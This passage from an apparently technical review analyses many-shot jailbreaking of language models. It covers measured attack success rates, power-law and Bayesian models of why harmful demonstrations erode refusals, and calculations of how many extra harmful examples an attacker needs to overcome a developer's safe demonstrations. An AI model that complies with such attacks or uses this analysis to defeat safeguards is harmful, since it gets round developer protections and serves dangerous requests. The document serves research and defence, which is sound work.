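| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Up to eight demonstrations had no visible effect. The judge was Claude 2.0 itself, prompted with about a dozen labelled examples. Its labels matched human labels about 98% of the time, so rates of one or two per cent could be judging errors. The increase from 16 demonstrations onwards is far too large to be explained by such errors. The rates were still rising at the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens.

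Other behaviours took fewer examples. Claude 2.0 insulted the user in more than half of its replies to harmless questions after about eight demonstrations of insults. On yes-or-no questions that probe for psychopathic traits, all five models tested (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) gave the undesirable answer almost every time once the prompt contained about 128 demonstrations. However, answering yes or no is a poor proxy for giving dangerous instructions, because it takes only one word and no hazardous knowledge.

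Part of the team independently repeated the attack with its own code on 200 HarmBench requests. With 128 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of them. PAIR, the most successful earlier attack on that model in HarmBench's tests, had succeeded on 2%. GPT-4 complied with 65% after only twenty demonstrations, which suggests that Claude 2.0 was much more resistant. The comparison is rough, because Anil and colleagues used a different judge and left out HarmBench's copyright requests. They also found that many-shot jailbreaking needs fewer demonstrations when combined with some other known jailbreaks.

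### The power law

Counting harmful replies gives no information while the count stays at zero, even if each added example is making such a reply more likely. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a given harmful reply. On every harmful task they tried, it followed a power law:

−E[ log P(harmful reply | n demonstrations) ] = C·n^(−α) + K.

- P is the probability of a particular harmful reply when the prompt contains n harmful demonstrations.
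- E is the average over many requests and many sets of demonstrations.
- The whole left side is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which falls as the harmful reply becomes more probable.
- C sets the height of the curve. With one demonstration, the NLL equals C + K.
- α sets how fast the NLL falls as n grows.
- K is the level that the NLL approaches but never goes below, however many demonstrations the attacker adds.

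If K is zero, each doubling of n divides the NLL by 2^α, and the curve is a straight line on log-log axes.

The rates for deceptive content in the table above can illustrate the arithmetic. The illustration treats each rate as if it were the probability P and sets K to zero, which is simpler than what Anil and colleagues did. With 32 demonstrations the rate is 18.4%, and −ln 0.184 is about 1.695. With 64 it is 36.7%, which gives 1.002. Doubling n has divided the NLL by 1.69, so α = log₂ 1.69 ≈ 0.759, and C = 1.695 × 32^0.759 ≈ 23.5. For 128 demonstrations, the formula then predicts

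23.5 × 128^(−0.759) ≈ 0.59, and e^(−0.59) ≈ 0.55.

The prediction is 55%, and Claude 2.0 gave harmful replies 51% of the time. The same C and α give 5.7% for 16 demonstrations, where the measured rate was 5.9%, and 66% for 205, where it was 73%. C and α therefore reproduce the general shape of the curve quite well. The same procedure is less accurate for illegal and regulated goods, where it predicts 53% at 128 demonstrations and the measured rate was 40%.

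Anil and colleagues plot far larger NLL values for these requests, in the hundreds. A long answer has many tokens, so any exact wording is very unlikely even when the model is almost certain to comply in some form. A falling NLL therefore shows that harmful answers are becoming more likely, but not how often the model will give one.

The formula also fails when there are no demonstrations, because n^(−α) is then infinite. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues suggest using C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K instead, where n_c is another fitted parameter. This version stays finite at n = 0 and fits better when there are few demonstrations, though they acknowledge that the extra parameter might account for some of the improvement.

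#### Harmless tasks and larger models

Ordinary in-context learning follows the same kind of law. Anil and colleagues gave Anthropic's base model for Claude 2.0 growing numbers of solved questions from six harmless datasets, on subjects including logic, trivia and common sense, and the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer fell as a power law. They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking and normal in-context learning share a mechanism. If so, a developer can't easily remove the weakness without making the model worse at learning from a user's legitimate examples. Fine-tuning against the attack raised the number of demonstrations needed but did not stop the effect from growing as more were added.

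A shared mechanism would also explain why larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer demonstrations, with α increasing with size. This pattern may not hold for all models. In an older model family, Anil and colleagues found that a single α for all sizes gave an accurate fit on two ordinary benchmarks, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, but not on the psychopathy questions.

### Evidence of a ceiling

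A power law doesn't imply that enough demonstrations will eventually break every model. If K is high enough, the probability of a harmful reply levels off while it is still tiny. In *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2024) report such a ceiling. Their attack worked without modification on Vicuna-7B and Starling-7B but failed on Llama models. Harmful demonstrations made harmful output more likely on the Llama models, but only up to a plateau, and Xhonneux and colleagues judged these models safe even with a very high number of examples.

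This seems to conflict with the 58% that Wei and colleagues measured on Llama-2 with only ten demonstrations. The studies may have used different examples, requests or standards of success, so neither result shows conclusively how resistant the Llama family is. Still, the smooth curves for Claude 2.0 may not hold for every model.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduces the power law on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, with the NLL of the harmful reply falling as the number of demonstrations rises. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, also found a steady fall in NLL on Llama-3.1-8B, but the attack success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. Replicating the law therefore doesn't show that an attacker would get answers. Kim and colleagues add that NLL tends to fall in any long context, which makes it a poor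 measure of attacks that depend on length, so they rely on success rates instead.

### Whether the content of the examples matters

In the rest of their study, Kim and colleagues challenge the idea that the model learns harmful behaviour from harmful examples at all. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They used 50 clearly harmful requests that models had refused when asked directly, and GPT-4o judged the replies. In a check on 500 samples, GPT-4o's judgements were right 96% of the time.

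To separate the effect of the number of demonstrations from that of prompt length, Kim and colleagues filled the same 128,000 tokens with about 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. Success followed total length much more closely than the number of examples, and it rose sharply near the maximum length. Dividing the harmful examples into six subjects made little difference. A varied set had no consistent advantage over a single subject, which contradicts what Anil and colleagues found on Claude 2.0. Kim and colleagues suggest that the source of the examples may explain the disagreement. They took theirs from public datasets, which a model may already have seen in training, while Anil and colleagues had a model without harmlessness training write new ones.

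Kim and colleagues then replaced the harmful examples with harmless questions and answers. The attack worked about as well, and on the Llama models it worked better. Ordinary essays and even meaningless filler text also led models to answer harmful requests. They conclude that long contexts weaken safety behaviour regardless of their content. A filter that searches prompts for harmful demonstrations would miss these attacks.

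Most of these prompts also began with an instruction to ignore the model's restrictions. When Kim and colleagues used an ordinary instruction to be helpful instead, the models largely resisted, although attacks still tended to succeed more often near the maximum length. The later experiments therefore measure the effect of long text on a model that is already under attack by other means. They don't show that a long, innocent conversation alone can make a model comply, and they don't rule out that harmful examples matter more without such an instruction.

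Success also did not rise steadily with length. Under the hostile instructions, it peaked early, at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, then fell, and rose again close to the limit. Learning from demonstrations should not normally get worse as they accumulate, so the dip suggests that something else is involved. Kim and colleagues mention that models generally handle long texts worse than short ones, but leave the mechanism open.

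A test on Llama-3.1-8B before instruction tuning may help reconcile the two accounts. On that version, harmful examples raised the success rate and harmless ones did not, as the original explanation of many-shot jailbreaking predicts. After tuning, the model was more resistant to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones. Tuning may have suppressed much of the learning that Anil and colleagues described, while leaving or creating a separate weakness in long contexts. However, this is a single small model, and harmful demonstrations worked on Claude 2.0 even though it had been through safety training.

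### Exposure of current models

A limited search found no success rate for many-shot attacks on any frontier model released in 2025 or 2026. The best-documented results for leading commercial models are still those for Claude 2.0 and the 2023 versions of GPT-4. Chen and colleagues measured an average success rate of 45.4% on more recent, small open models using 50 harmful demonstrations, which shows that such models were still vulnerable in 2025, at least without a defence.

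Developers have known about the problem for more than two years. Anthropic briefed other AI companies before publishing its results in April 2024 and reported that it had already added mitigations to its own systems. Kim and colleagues note that Meta reported better resistance to many-shot attacks in Llama 3.1 after supervised fine-tuning. Neither company's statement gives a current attack success rate, and mitigations around a commercial model may block an attack that would work on the model alone.

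Newer safety reports describe related tests. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes multi-turn tests, in which the model behaved broadly like its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and separate tests of resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads). OpenAI has run jailbreak tests on its own models and Anthropic's Claude 4 models to assess the general robustness of safeguards built in by training. Results like these can't replace a many-shot test, because in an ordinary multi-turn test the model writes its own replies and can refuse at each turn, whereas a many-shot attacker fills the history with compliant replies that the model never gave.

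The older results don't support a confident extrapolation either. Today's context windows hold many times the 70,000 tokens of the longest attack on Claude 2.0, and the trend within that family would make larger models more vulnerable. Safety training has also changed, which could have lowered α or raised K. According to the Opus 5 card, safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API with no system prompt, and the API is where an attacker can write the assistant's earlier turns.

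## Why a few examples change what a model will refuse

Ten harmful demonstrations raised the share of AdvBench requests that Vicuna answered from 1% to 87%. Researchers have proposed two explanations for effects like this. The first is that the model can already produce both refusals and harmful answers, and the demonstrations are evidence of which kind of text it is continuing. The second is that the demonstrations act as temporary fine-tuning, changing the model's internal processing much as a short round of training on them would.

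### The model as a mixture

Wei and colleagues formalise the evidence account by treating the model P as a blend of two probability distributions over text:

P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S.

P_H generates harmful replies and P_S generates safe ones. The weight on P_H, λ, lies between 0 and 1, and safety training makes it small. Wei and colleagues think λ can't realistically reach zero, because language is complex and the training text contains toxic material.

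Someone who starts reading a transcript in the middle can guess from the assistant's earlier replies whether it will refuse the next request. The mixture works similarly. λ is the prior, the weight on P_H before any evidence, and each demonstration shifts weight towards the distribution more likely to have produced it.

The calculation rests on three assumptions:

- Requests carry no evidence. After any earlier text p, both distributions give the next request q the same probability, so P_H(q|p) = P_S(q|p).
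- Each distribution ignores the earlier conversation when it generates a reply. For any set of demonstrations d, P_H(a|d, q) = P_H(a|q) and P_S(a|d, q) = P_S(a|q).
- The two kinds of reply are easy to tell apart. If a_H is the most probable reply to a harmful request under P_H, then ln[P_H(a_H|q) / P_S(a_H|q)] > Δ, where Δ is a fixed positive number. The most probable reply under P_S favours P_S by at least the same margin.

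The proof takes the ratio of the whole prompt's probability under P_S to its probability under P_H. The requests cancel out because both distributions give them the same probability. Each harmful reply multiplies the ratio by less than e^(−Δ), so k of them bring it below e^(−kΔ). Wei and colleagues score the harmfulness of any reply from 0 to 1 and call the expected score the risk. They show that after k harmful demonstrations, the model's risk is within (2/λ)e^(−kΔ) of the risk under P_H alone.

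Their Theorem 4.5 turns this into a number of demonstrations. To bring the risk within ε of P_H's risk, it is enough to have

k ≥ (1/Δ) [ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)]

harmful demonstrations. To bring the risk down to within ε of P_S's risk, it is enough to have

k ≥ (1/Δ) [ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε)]

safe ones.

If λ = 0.001, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.05, the harmful distribution has a thousandth of the weight, and each demonstration is at least e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable under its own distribution as under the other. The formula then gives (0.693 + 6.908 + 2.996)/2 ≈ 5.30 for harmful demonstrations, so six are enough. It gives (0.693 + 0.001 + 2.996)/2 ≈ 1.85 for safe ones, so two are enough.

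The difference comes entirely from the middle term, which depends on how safe the model was to begin with. Refusals and compliant answers are equally strong evidence, since Δ is the same for both, but harmful demonstrations have to overcome prior odds of 999 to 1. The prior still gives limited protection, because if further training made λ a thousand times smaller, the number of harmful demonstrations that suffice would rise only from six to nine.

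### What the theorem leaves unexplained

The theorem gives numbers that are sufficient, which may be more than the model needs. If each harmful demonstration is exactly e² times as probable under P_H, the weight on P_H after k of them is

λe^(kΔ) / (λe^(kΔ) + 1 − λ).

The log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two weights, then rise by exactly 2 with each demonstration.

| Harmful demonstrations | Log-odds of P_H | Weight on P_H |
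|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1 | −4.9 | 0.7% |
| 2 | −2.9 | 5.2% |
| 3 | −0.9 | 28.8% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 74.9% |
| 5 | 3.1 | 95.7% |
| 6 | 5.1 | 99.4% |

Each demonstration shifts the log-odds by the same amount, but the model's behaviour changes suddenly, mostly between the second and fifth demonstrations. Five demonstrations are enough for ε = 0.05, because they leave only 4.3% of the weight on P_S. The theorem requires six because its proof uses a loose bound.

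The generous bound matters more for safe demonstrations. With no demonstrations, the risk of a plain harmful request is at most 0.001 above P_S's risk, well within the target of 0.05. The model therefore meets the target without safe demonstrations, so a developer can't use the theorem's figure of two to decide how many to include.

The assumptions are hard to reconcile with the effect of safe demonstrations on jailbreaks, which is their main use. If requests carry no evidence, adding a GCG string to a request can't move any weight to P_H. Vicuna answered 1% of plain AdvBench requests, so its λ should be about 1% or less, assuming P_H nearly always answers. When transferred GCG strings raised the success rate to 60%, nearly all of those answers would have to come from P_S. Safe demonstrations can only move weight towards P_S, so they should have made almost no difference, but two of them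 cut the rate to 4%.

A natural fix is to count the jailbreak text as evidence for P_H, which the refusals then offset. This keeps the mixture but drops the assumption about requests. That assumption was doubtful anyway, because in real text a person whose dangerous requests keep being answered probably goes on to ask different things from one who keeps being refused.

### Whether the evidence keeps its strength

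The assumption that each distribution ignores earlier conversation is false for ordinary dialogue, where a reply to "make it shorter" depends on what came before. It is less obviously false for a series of unrelated harmful requests. The proof relies on this assumption to treat every reply as new evidence, so that the tenth compliant answer counts as much as the first.

Suppose instead that P_S adapts to its context. After nine compliant answers in the same format and tone, a tenth is fairly predictable even under P_S. The ratio between the two probabilities is then close to one, so the tenth answer adds little evidence. The mixture idea allows this, but the total evidence would no longer grow by at least Δ with each answer.

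The measured power law for many-shot jailbreaking suggests that something like this happens. In the mixture, once P_H has most of the weight, each additional demonstration multiplies the remaining gap by roughly e^(−Δ), so the gap shrinks exponentially. Under a power law, the number of demonstrations must double each time to shrink the gap by the same factor.

On deceptive requests, Claude 2.0's rate of harmful replies was 5.9% with 16 demonstrations and 18.4% with 32. If those rates stand in for the weight on P_H, the log-odds rose by about 0.08 per demonstration. At that pace, the rate would have reached 74% with 64 demonstrations and 99.8% with 128, but the measured rates were 36.7% and 51.2%. Between 16 and 205 demonstrations, the log-odds rose by about 1 per doubling on average, so each later demonstration added much less than an early one.

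This comparison isn't decisive, because the rates are averages over many requests. If some requests have a much smaller λ than others, the average can rise slowly even though the evidence for each request accumulates at a constant rate.

Other results are harder to explain with a mixture of only two distributions. Anil and colleagues found that demonstrations of discriminatory content did not make Claude 2.0 produce deceptive content, though a varied set of demonstrations did. A single P_H that covers every kind of harm does not explain the difference. Kim and colleagues found that harmless questions and answers also weakened models under a hostile instruction. Both distributions should give a harmless answer about the same probability, so it would not be evidence for either one.

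The ceiling that Xhonneux and colleagues reported on Llama models is easier to reconcile with the theorem, which guarantees only that the risk approaches P_H's own risk. If P_H rarely gives a usable answer to some request, no number of demonstrations will produce one.

### Bayesian curves fitted to real models

Whether real models follow Bayesian curves is a separate question from whether these particular assumptions hold. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for the probability of the next example after n examples of the same kind:

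p(n) = [(P⁺)^(Kn+1) ρ⁺ + (P⁻)^(Kn+1) ρ⁻] / [(P⁺)^(Kn) ρ⁺ + (P⁻)^(Kn) ρ⁻].

P⁺ is the probability of such an example under the matching task, P⁻ is its probability under the alternatives, and ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the priors. K measures how much each example counts. The derivation assumes the examples are identical, and K doesn't change with n, so this law also converges exponentially.

Arora and colleagues fitted a Bayesian scaling law to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The data covered reasoning questions, personality questions and a set of many-shot jailbreaks built from HarmBench. The Bayesian law's average error was 0.163, compared with 0.168 for a power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve, and most differences between the laws were not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning,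 but don't claim to have proved that the models are Bayesian.

An exponential law did as well as a power law, possibly because the errors were measured on probabilities rather than their logarithms. Measured this way, a law can be badly wrong about a very unlikely reply and still have a small error. The fits also leave out the last tenth of each context window, where many models got worse at the task. This omission may matter for safety, because Kim and colleagues saw attacks become more successful near the maximum length.

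The Bayesian law extrapolated best in tests on small models trained from scratch on artificial data. Fitted to the first 5% of each curve, it predicted the rest with an error of 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law. Developers would like to predict many-shot failures from a few examples in the same way, but these tests don't show that this works on commercial models.

Arora and colleagues also used the law's parameters to study what safety training changes, by comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the prior for the unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples the estimated weight on them still approached its maximum. They infer that tuning mostly changes how likely the model is to start behaving harmfully and leaves its knowledge of how to do so intact. Anil and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning against many-shot jailbreaking delayed the attack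 but did not stop it.

The tuned model generally learned from examples better than the base model did, but not on the HarmBench data, the case that matters most, so tuning may have done more there than lower a prior. In the artificial setting, small amounts of ordinary fine-tuning mainly changed the prior, while preference training, which teaches a model to favour one kind of output over another, changed more of what the models had learned. Arora and colleagues suggest that real instruction tuning may use too little computation, compared with the original training, to remove a behaviour.

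#### Evidence with diminishing returns

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, let the evidence from each example decline. Their model of the log-odds of a behaviour after N examples is

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m.

Here b is the prior log-odds, γ sets the strength of the examples, and α sets how quickly their value declines. An ideal Bayesian learner under their assumptions would accumulate evidence in proportion to N. They multiply that by N^(−α) to match the power laws found in earlier work, so they assume the slowdown rather than derive it from Bayesian reasoning.

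The last term describes activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations to encourage a behaviour. The vector is the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of text, and m is how strongly it is applied. Steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains, so Bigelow and colleagues interpret it as a change of prior.

They tested the model on yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism, with up to 128 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98, and two other small language models gave similar results. The model also predicted the number of examples at which the persona's answer became more likely than the alternative. These results strongly support adding the effects of examples and steering in log-odds. But the tests held out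 steering strengths, not numbers of examples, so they are weaker evidence about extrapolating to longer prompts. None of the tests measured refusals.

The diminishing returns favour the developer. Without steering, the harmful behaviour becomes the more likely one at

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

For example, making the prior log-odds twice as negative would double the number of examples an attacker needs in the basic mixture, where α is zero, but would quadruple it if α were 0.5.

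The formula isn't quite a power law either. Once the behaviour is nearly certain, its negative log-likelihood falls roughly as e^(−γN^(1−α)), which is slower than an exponential in N but eventually faster than any power law. The high correlations therefore don't show which curve is right at large N.

### Demonstrations as temporary fine-tuning

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), which proposes SafeEnd, examines how harmful demonstrations affect a model's activations. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B a fixed harmful query after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations and recorded the activations at the final token. They plotted these on two axes fitted to harmful and harmless prompts without demonstrations, so that the plot separated the two kinds of prompt.

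With one demonstration, the activations lay among those of harmful prompts, which the models refuse. As the number of demonstrations rose, the activations moved steadily towards those of harmless prompts, and with 16 they formed a separate cluster on the harmless side. The query stayed the same, so the text before it caused the shift.

The plot doesn't show that the drift causes the model to comply. It also has no comparison with harmless demonstrations of the same length, which would separate the effect of harmful content from that of a longer prompt. The paper calls the drift near-linear, but a roughly straight path doesn't mean that every demonstration moves the query equally far.

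#### The first-order derivation

To explain the drift, the paper compares the demonstrations with training data. Let L_i be the loss on demonstration i, which is high when the model finds the harmful answer improbable. Fine-tuning on N demonstrations moves the weights θ in the direction that reduces the total loss:

θ_harm = θ − s Σ ∇L_i,

where s is the step size and the sum runs over all N demonstrations. The paper then draws on an earlier result that the effect of context on part of a transformer can be written as a series of small changes to its weights. The stored weights remain the same, but the model processes the query as if they had changed.

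The next step writes the query's activation Z(x) as though the model had taken a small training step on the demonstrations. A first-order Taylor expansion, which keeps only the part of the change proportional to the step, gives

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) Σ ∇Z(x) ∇L_i.

The gradient ∇Z(x) describes how the query's activation responds to changes in the weights, and η is the size of the implied step. A demonstration has a large effect if the weight changes that make its answer more probable also change the query's activation a lot.

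The factor 1/N makes it hard for the activation formula to explain many-shot attacks, where experiments show that drift grows with the number of demonstrations. The fine-tuning formula adds up the gradients, but the activation formula averages them. If every demonstration contributes the same shift v, the average is v whether there is one demonstration or sixteen. More examples may cancel out accidental features of individual requests and make the direction more consistent, but they don't make the shift larger. The derivation would predict growing drift only if η grew with N or later demonstrations had stronger effects, and the paper establishes neither.

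An earlier step in the argument also has a gap. The paper defines the activation after the demonstrations as the activation after a training step, then expands this definition. The expansion shows what a small training step would do, but not that reading the demonstrations has the same effect. The earlier result about context and weights only partly fills this gap, because a change that can be written as a weight update need not be the update that training would produce. The paper acknowledges that its account is an approximation and omits details of the architecture and of how particular models were aligned.

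The approximation also assumes a small shift, while the measured one carried the query from one side of the plot to the other.

### What the two accounts predict

Both accounts predict that harmful demonstrations make a model more likely to comply, that safe ones make it more likely to refuse, and that the effect disappears when the demonstrations are removed from the prompt. Both also allow examples on one subject to affect requests on another. The main results for ICA and ICD agree with these predictions, so those results don't favour either account.

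The two accounts differ on how the subject of the examples matters. In the basic mixture account, a demonstration matters only through how strongly it favours P_H or P_S. In the fine-tuning account, it also matters how much the demonstration and the query depend on the same weights, so examples close to the query should usually work better. Anil and colleagues found that they did for most kinds of request on Claude 2.0, but Kim and colleagues found no consistent benefit from particular subjects on other models.

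The accounts also differ on the effect of likely replies. The SafeEnd paper argues that one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples because it produces an unusually large gradient. But an aligned model already gives refusals a high probability, and training on a likely answer normally produces a small gradient. A refusal might become unlikely after many compliant answers, but the first-order formula leaves out that change because it calculates every gradient at the original weights. In the mixture account, a refusal's effect depends on how much more probable it is under P_S than under P_H, regardless of its overall probability.

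The order of the demonstrations doesn't matter in either formula, because the mixture multiplies their probabilities and the first-order formula adds their gradients. Real fine-tuning can depend on order, so a more complete version of the fine-tuning account might explain why SafeEnd's refusal worked much better at the end of the prompt than at the start.

The drift in activations doesn't favour the fine-tuning account over the evidence account, because the two may describe the same process at different levels. Bigelow and colleagues found that moving activations along a suitable direction shifted the log-odds of a behaviour in proportion, at least for moderate steering. A query's drift towards the harmless region could therefore be how a growing weight on P_H appears inside the network. Earlier experiments with models trained on artificial tasks haven't settled the matter either. According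 to Arora and colleagues, researchers have variously concluded that such models approximate Bayesian inference, gradient descent, or different methods depending on the task, model size and stage of training.

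## Developer's and attacker's examples in the same prompt

Wei and colleagues' theorem covers prompts whose demonstrations are all harmful or all safe. The shopping assistant's prompt had one of each, and a customer could add many more harmful ones. The number needed for the attack to succeed depends first on the threat model, meaning what each side can write, know and change.

### What each side controls

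With s safe demonstrations and h harmful ones, the model receives

[x₁, r₁, …, x_s, r_s, q₁, a₁, …, q_h, a_h, x],

where each r is a refusal, each a is a compliant answer, and x is the request that the attacker wants answered.

| | Developer | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Writes | The system message and the s safe demonstrations | The h harmful demonstrations and the final request |
| Position | At the start | After the developer's text |
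| Chooses the text | Once, for all users | Afresh for each request |
| Knows | Attacks that are already public | The model's replies and, at worst, the developer's exact examples |
| Cannot change | The attacker's text | The developer's text or the model's weights |
| Succeeds if | The model refuses harmful requests and still helps with harmless ones | The model answers x |

Wei and colleagues used this order when they tested their attack against their defence. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* describes similar limits. Its attacker can't see the model's weights or activations and works only through the conversation, and its defender can add text but can't filter or alter what the attacker wrote.

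The attacker has the advantage of moving second. The developer needs one set of examples that works for every request, while the attacker can tailor a set to a single request and add more examples if it fails. The attacker doesn't need to know s, because adding harmful demonstrations until the model complies works just as well.

The attacker's examples are usually text inside one user message, but they can be genuine assistant turns if the model's maker adds safe demonstrations to API requests. The formulas below are the same in both cases.

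### The odds with both kinds of demonstration

The formula in this part is this report's own derivation, not a published result. It extends Wei and colleagues' mixture model and keeps its assumptions about requests and context. Before any demonstrations, the odds of harmful behaviour are λ/(1 − λ). Each reply in the prompt then multiplies the odds by its probability under P_H divided by its probability under P_S. Suppose that every compliant answer is exactly e^Δ times as probable under P_H, and every refusal exactly e^Δ times as probable under P_S. The odds become

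λ/(1 − λ) · e^(Δ(h − s)).

With λ = 0.001 and Δ = 2, as in the earlier example, the odds are even when h − s = ln(999)/2 ≈ 3.45. The attacker therefore needs four harmful demonstrations to pass even odds when s = 0, and six when s = 2.

With the attack fixed at four harmful demonstrations, adding two refusals to the prompt cuts the weight on P_H from 74.9% to 5.2%. The attacker can bring it back to 74.9% by adding two more harmful demonstrations. In this formula, the number of extra harmful demonstrations needed to cancel s refusals (the offset) is always s, whatever the values of λ and Δ. A better-aligned model takes more harmful demonstrations to break, but the attacker still needs only one extra demonstration per refusal.

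Treating refusals and compliant answers as equally strong is a new assumption. Wei and colleagues assume that each reply favours its own distribution by at least Δ, which is enough when the replies are all refusals or all compliant. In a mixed prompt, a refusal worth far more than Δ could cancel several compliant answers. If a refusal shifts the log-odds by Δ_S and a compliant answer by Δ_H, the attacker needs s·Δ_S/Δ_H compliant answers to offset s refusals. For example, offsetting two refusals that are each twice as strong as a compliant answer would take four compliant answers.

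Nothing in the formula records who wrote a reply. The same is true of the more general Bayesian rule that Wang and colleagues use,

P(θ|F) ∝ P(θ) ∏ P(yᵢ|xᵢ, θ),

where θ is a possible behaviour and F is the set of examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). Each example counts according to its text alone, so a developer's refusal has no more authority than a stranger's.

The odds rise without limit as h grows, but the probability of a harmful answer may still level off, as Xhonneux and colleagues found on Llama models. If it does, an offset exists only for success rates below the plateau.

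### A theorem about preset prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a related result for any well-behaved text that a developer puts first. They also treat the model as a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the initial weight on P₋. They give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). P₋ has an expected score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt. An attack succeeds if it brings the expected score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, where ε can be as small as the attacker likes.

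If the preset prompt is m sentences long, their proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, some attack of the following length (also in sentences) succeeds:

(1/β)[ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] + (β′/β)m + (σ/β)√(m/δ) + 1.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- After any text that ends with a badly behaved sentence, each further sentence drawn from P₋ favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average, measured as a difference in log-probability.
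- Each sentence drawn from P₊ favours P₊ by less than β′ on average.
- The variance of this evidence grows by less than σ² per sentence.
- P₋ gives every badly behaved sentence a higher probability than P₊ does.
- The preset prompt is a random sample from P₊.

The first term is the length that suffices with no preset prompt. The second is proportional to m. It corresponds to s·Δ_S/Δ_H in the formula for demonstrations, because β′ limits the strength of the developer's sentences and β is the minimum strength of the attacker's. The square-root term allows for a preset prompt that happens to be unusually strong evidence for P₊, which is why the theorem holds only with probability 1 − δ. The final 1 accounts for a badly behaved sentence that the attacker adds at the start so that the first assumption applies.

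However long the preset prompt is, some attack is long enough to overcome it. Wolf and colleagues write that the attack's length "must be linear" in the length of the preset prompt, but the proof gives only an upper bound on the length needed. A shorter attack might also work, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the developer any minimum amount of protection. A cap on the length of users' messages could help, as the paper suggests, but only if it were below the length of the shortest attack that works.

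Their experiments on Llama 2 13B chat show how loose the bound can be. P₋ isn't available separately, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to be disagreeable as a substitute. They estimated β = 20, β′ = 30 and σ² = 50. For a preset prompt of four sentences and δ = 0.1, the last three terms are then 6, 2.2 and 1, or about nine extra sentences. But putting a default aligning prompt in front of the attack delayed misalignment by only about one sentence. The test concerned disagreeable statements, so it gives little evidence of how quickly a model would give dangerous instructions.

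Another of their theorems covers live conversations, in which the model writes its own replies. Most of the early replies come from P₊, so each one acts like more preset text, and the attack length at which the theorem guarantees success grows with the total length of the replies. An attacker can avoid this increase by sending an invented dialogue as a single query, as Anil and colleagues did.

### The direct test on Vicuna

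Wei and colleagues put the developer's refusals and the attacker's compliant answers into one prompt on Vicuna-7B. Vicuna had written the refusals itself, and the compliant answers came from attacking it with GCG. Both sets of examples were therefore close to the model's own style, which makes the comparison fairer than if one side had used unfamiliar text. The table shows the attack success rate on AdvBench in per cent.

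| Safe demonstrations | 1 harmful demonstration | 5 harmful | 10 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 45 | 87 |
| 1 | 2 | 38 | 59 |
| 2 | 1 | 36 | 56 |

Two example refusals almost eliminated the effect of a single harmful demonstration. They lowered the success rate by only nine points against five harmful demonstrations and by 31 points against ten, but the attack with ten still succeeded more than half the time. Wei and colleagues note that a developer could also put the safe demonstrations after the existing conversation, but they did not test this.

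The results agree with the odds formula in the simple case of one demonstration of each kind. The odds should then return to their starting value, and Vicuna answered 2% of requests, compared with 1% when the prompt had no demonstrations.

The formula fits the rest of the table less well. If we treat each success rate as the weight on P_H, two refusals should lower the log-odds by the same amount in every column. The measured drops were about 2.2 against one harmful demonstration, 0.4 against five and 1.7 against ten. Estimating Δ from the undefended rates at five and ten gives 0.42 per demonstration. The formula then predicts that two refusals will reduce the success rate to 26% against five harmful demonstrations and 74% against ten, but the measured rates were 36% and 56%.

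The second refusal also did much less than the first, lowering the success rate against ten harmful demonstrations by three points, compared with 28 for the first. If all demonstrations were equally strong, both refusals should have shifted the log-odds equally. The refusals may have been so similar that, after the first, another was fairly probable even under P_H, which would make the second weak evidence for P_S. A developer in this position would gain little from a second refusal of the same kind, although the three-point drop may be partly chance.

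### How many extra examples the attacker needs

The offset can be estimated from the table by comparing how many harmful demonstrations produce the same success rate with and without the defence. This comparison needs values between the measured points, so the estimate here assumes that the log-odds change linearly between them.

Without a defence, five harmful demonstrations gave a rate of 45%. With two refusals in the prompt, the log-odds rose from −0.58 at five harmful demonstrations to 0.24 at ten, or 0.163 per demonstration. A rate of 45% corresponds to log-odds of −0.20, so the attacker reaches it at

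5 + (0.58 − 0.20)/0.163 ≈ 7.3

harmful demonstrations. The two refusals cost the attacker about two extra examples.

At 56%, the defended attack used ten. The undefended log-odds rose from −0.20 at five to 1.90 at ten, or 0.42 per demonstration, and passed 0.24 at

5 + (0.24 + 0.20)/0.42 ≈ 6.

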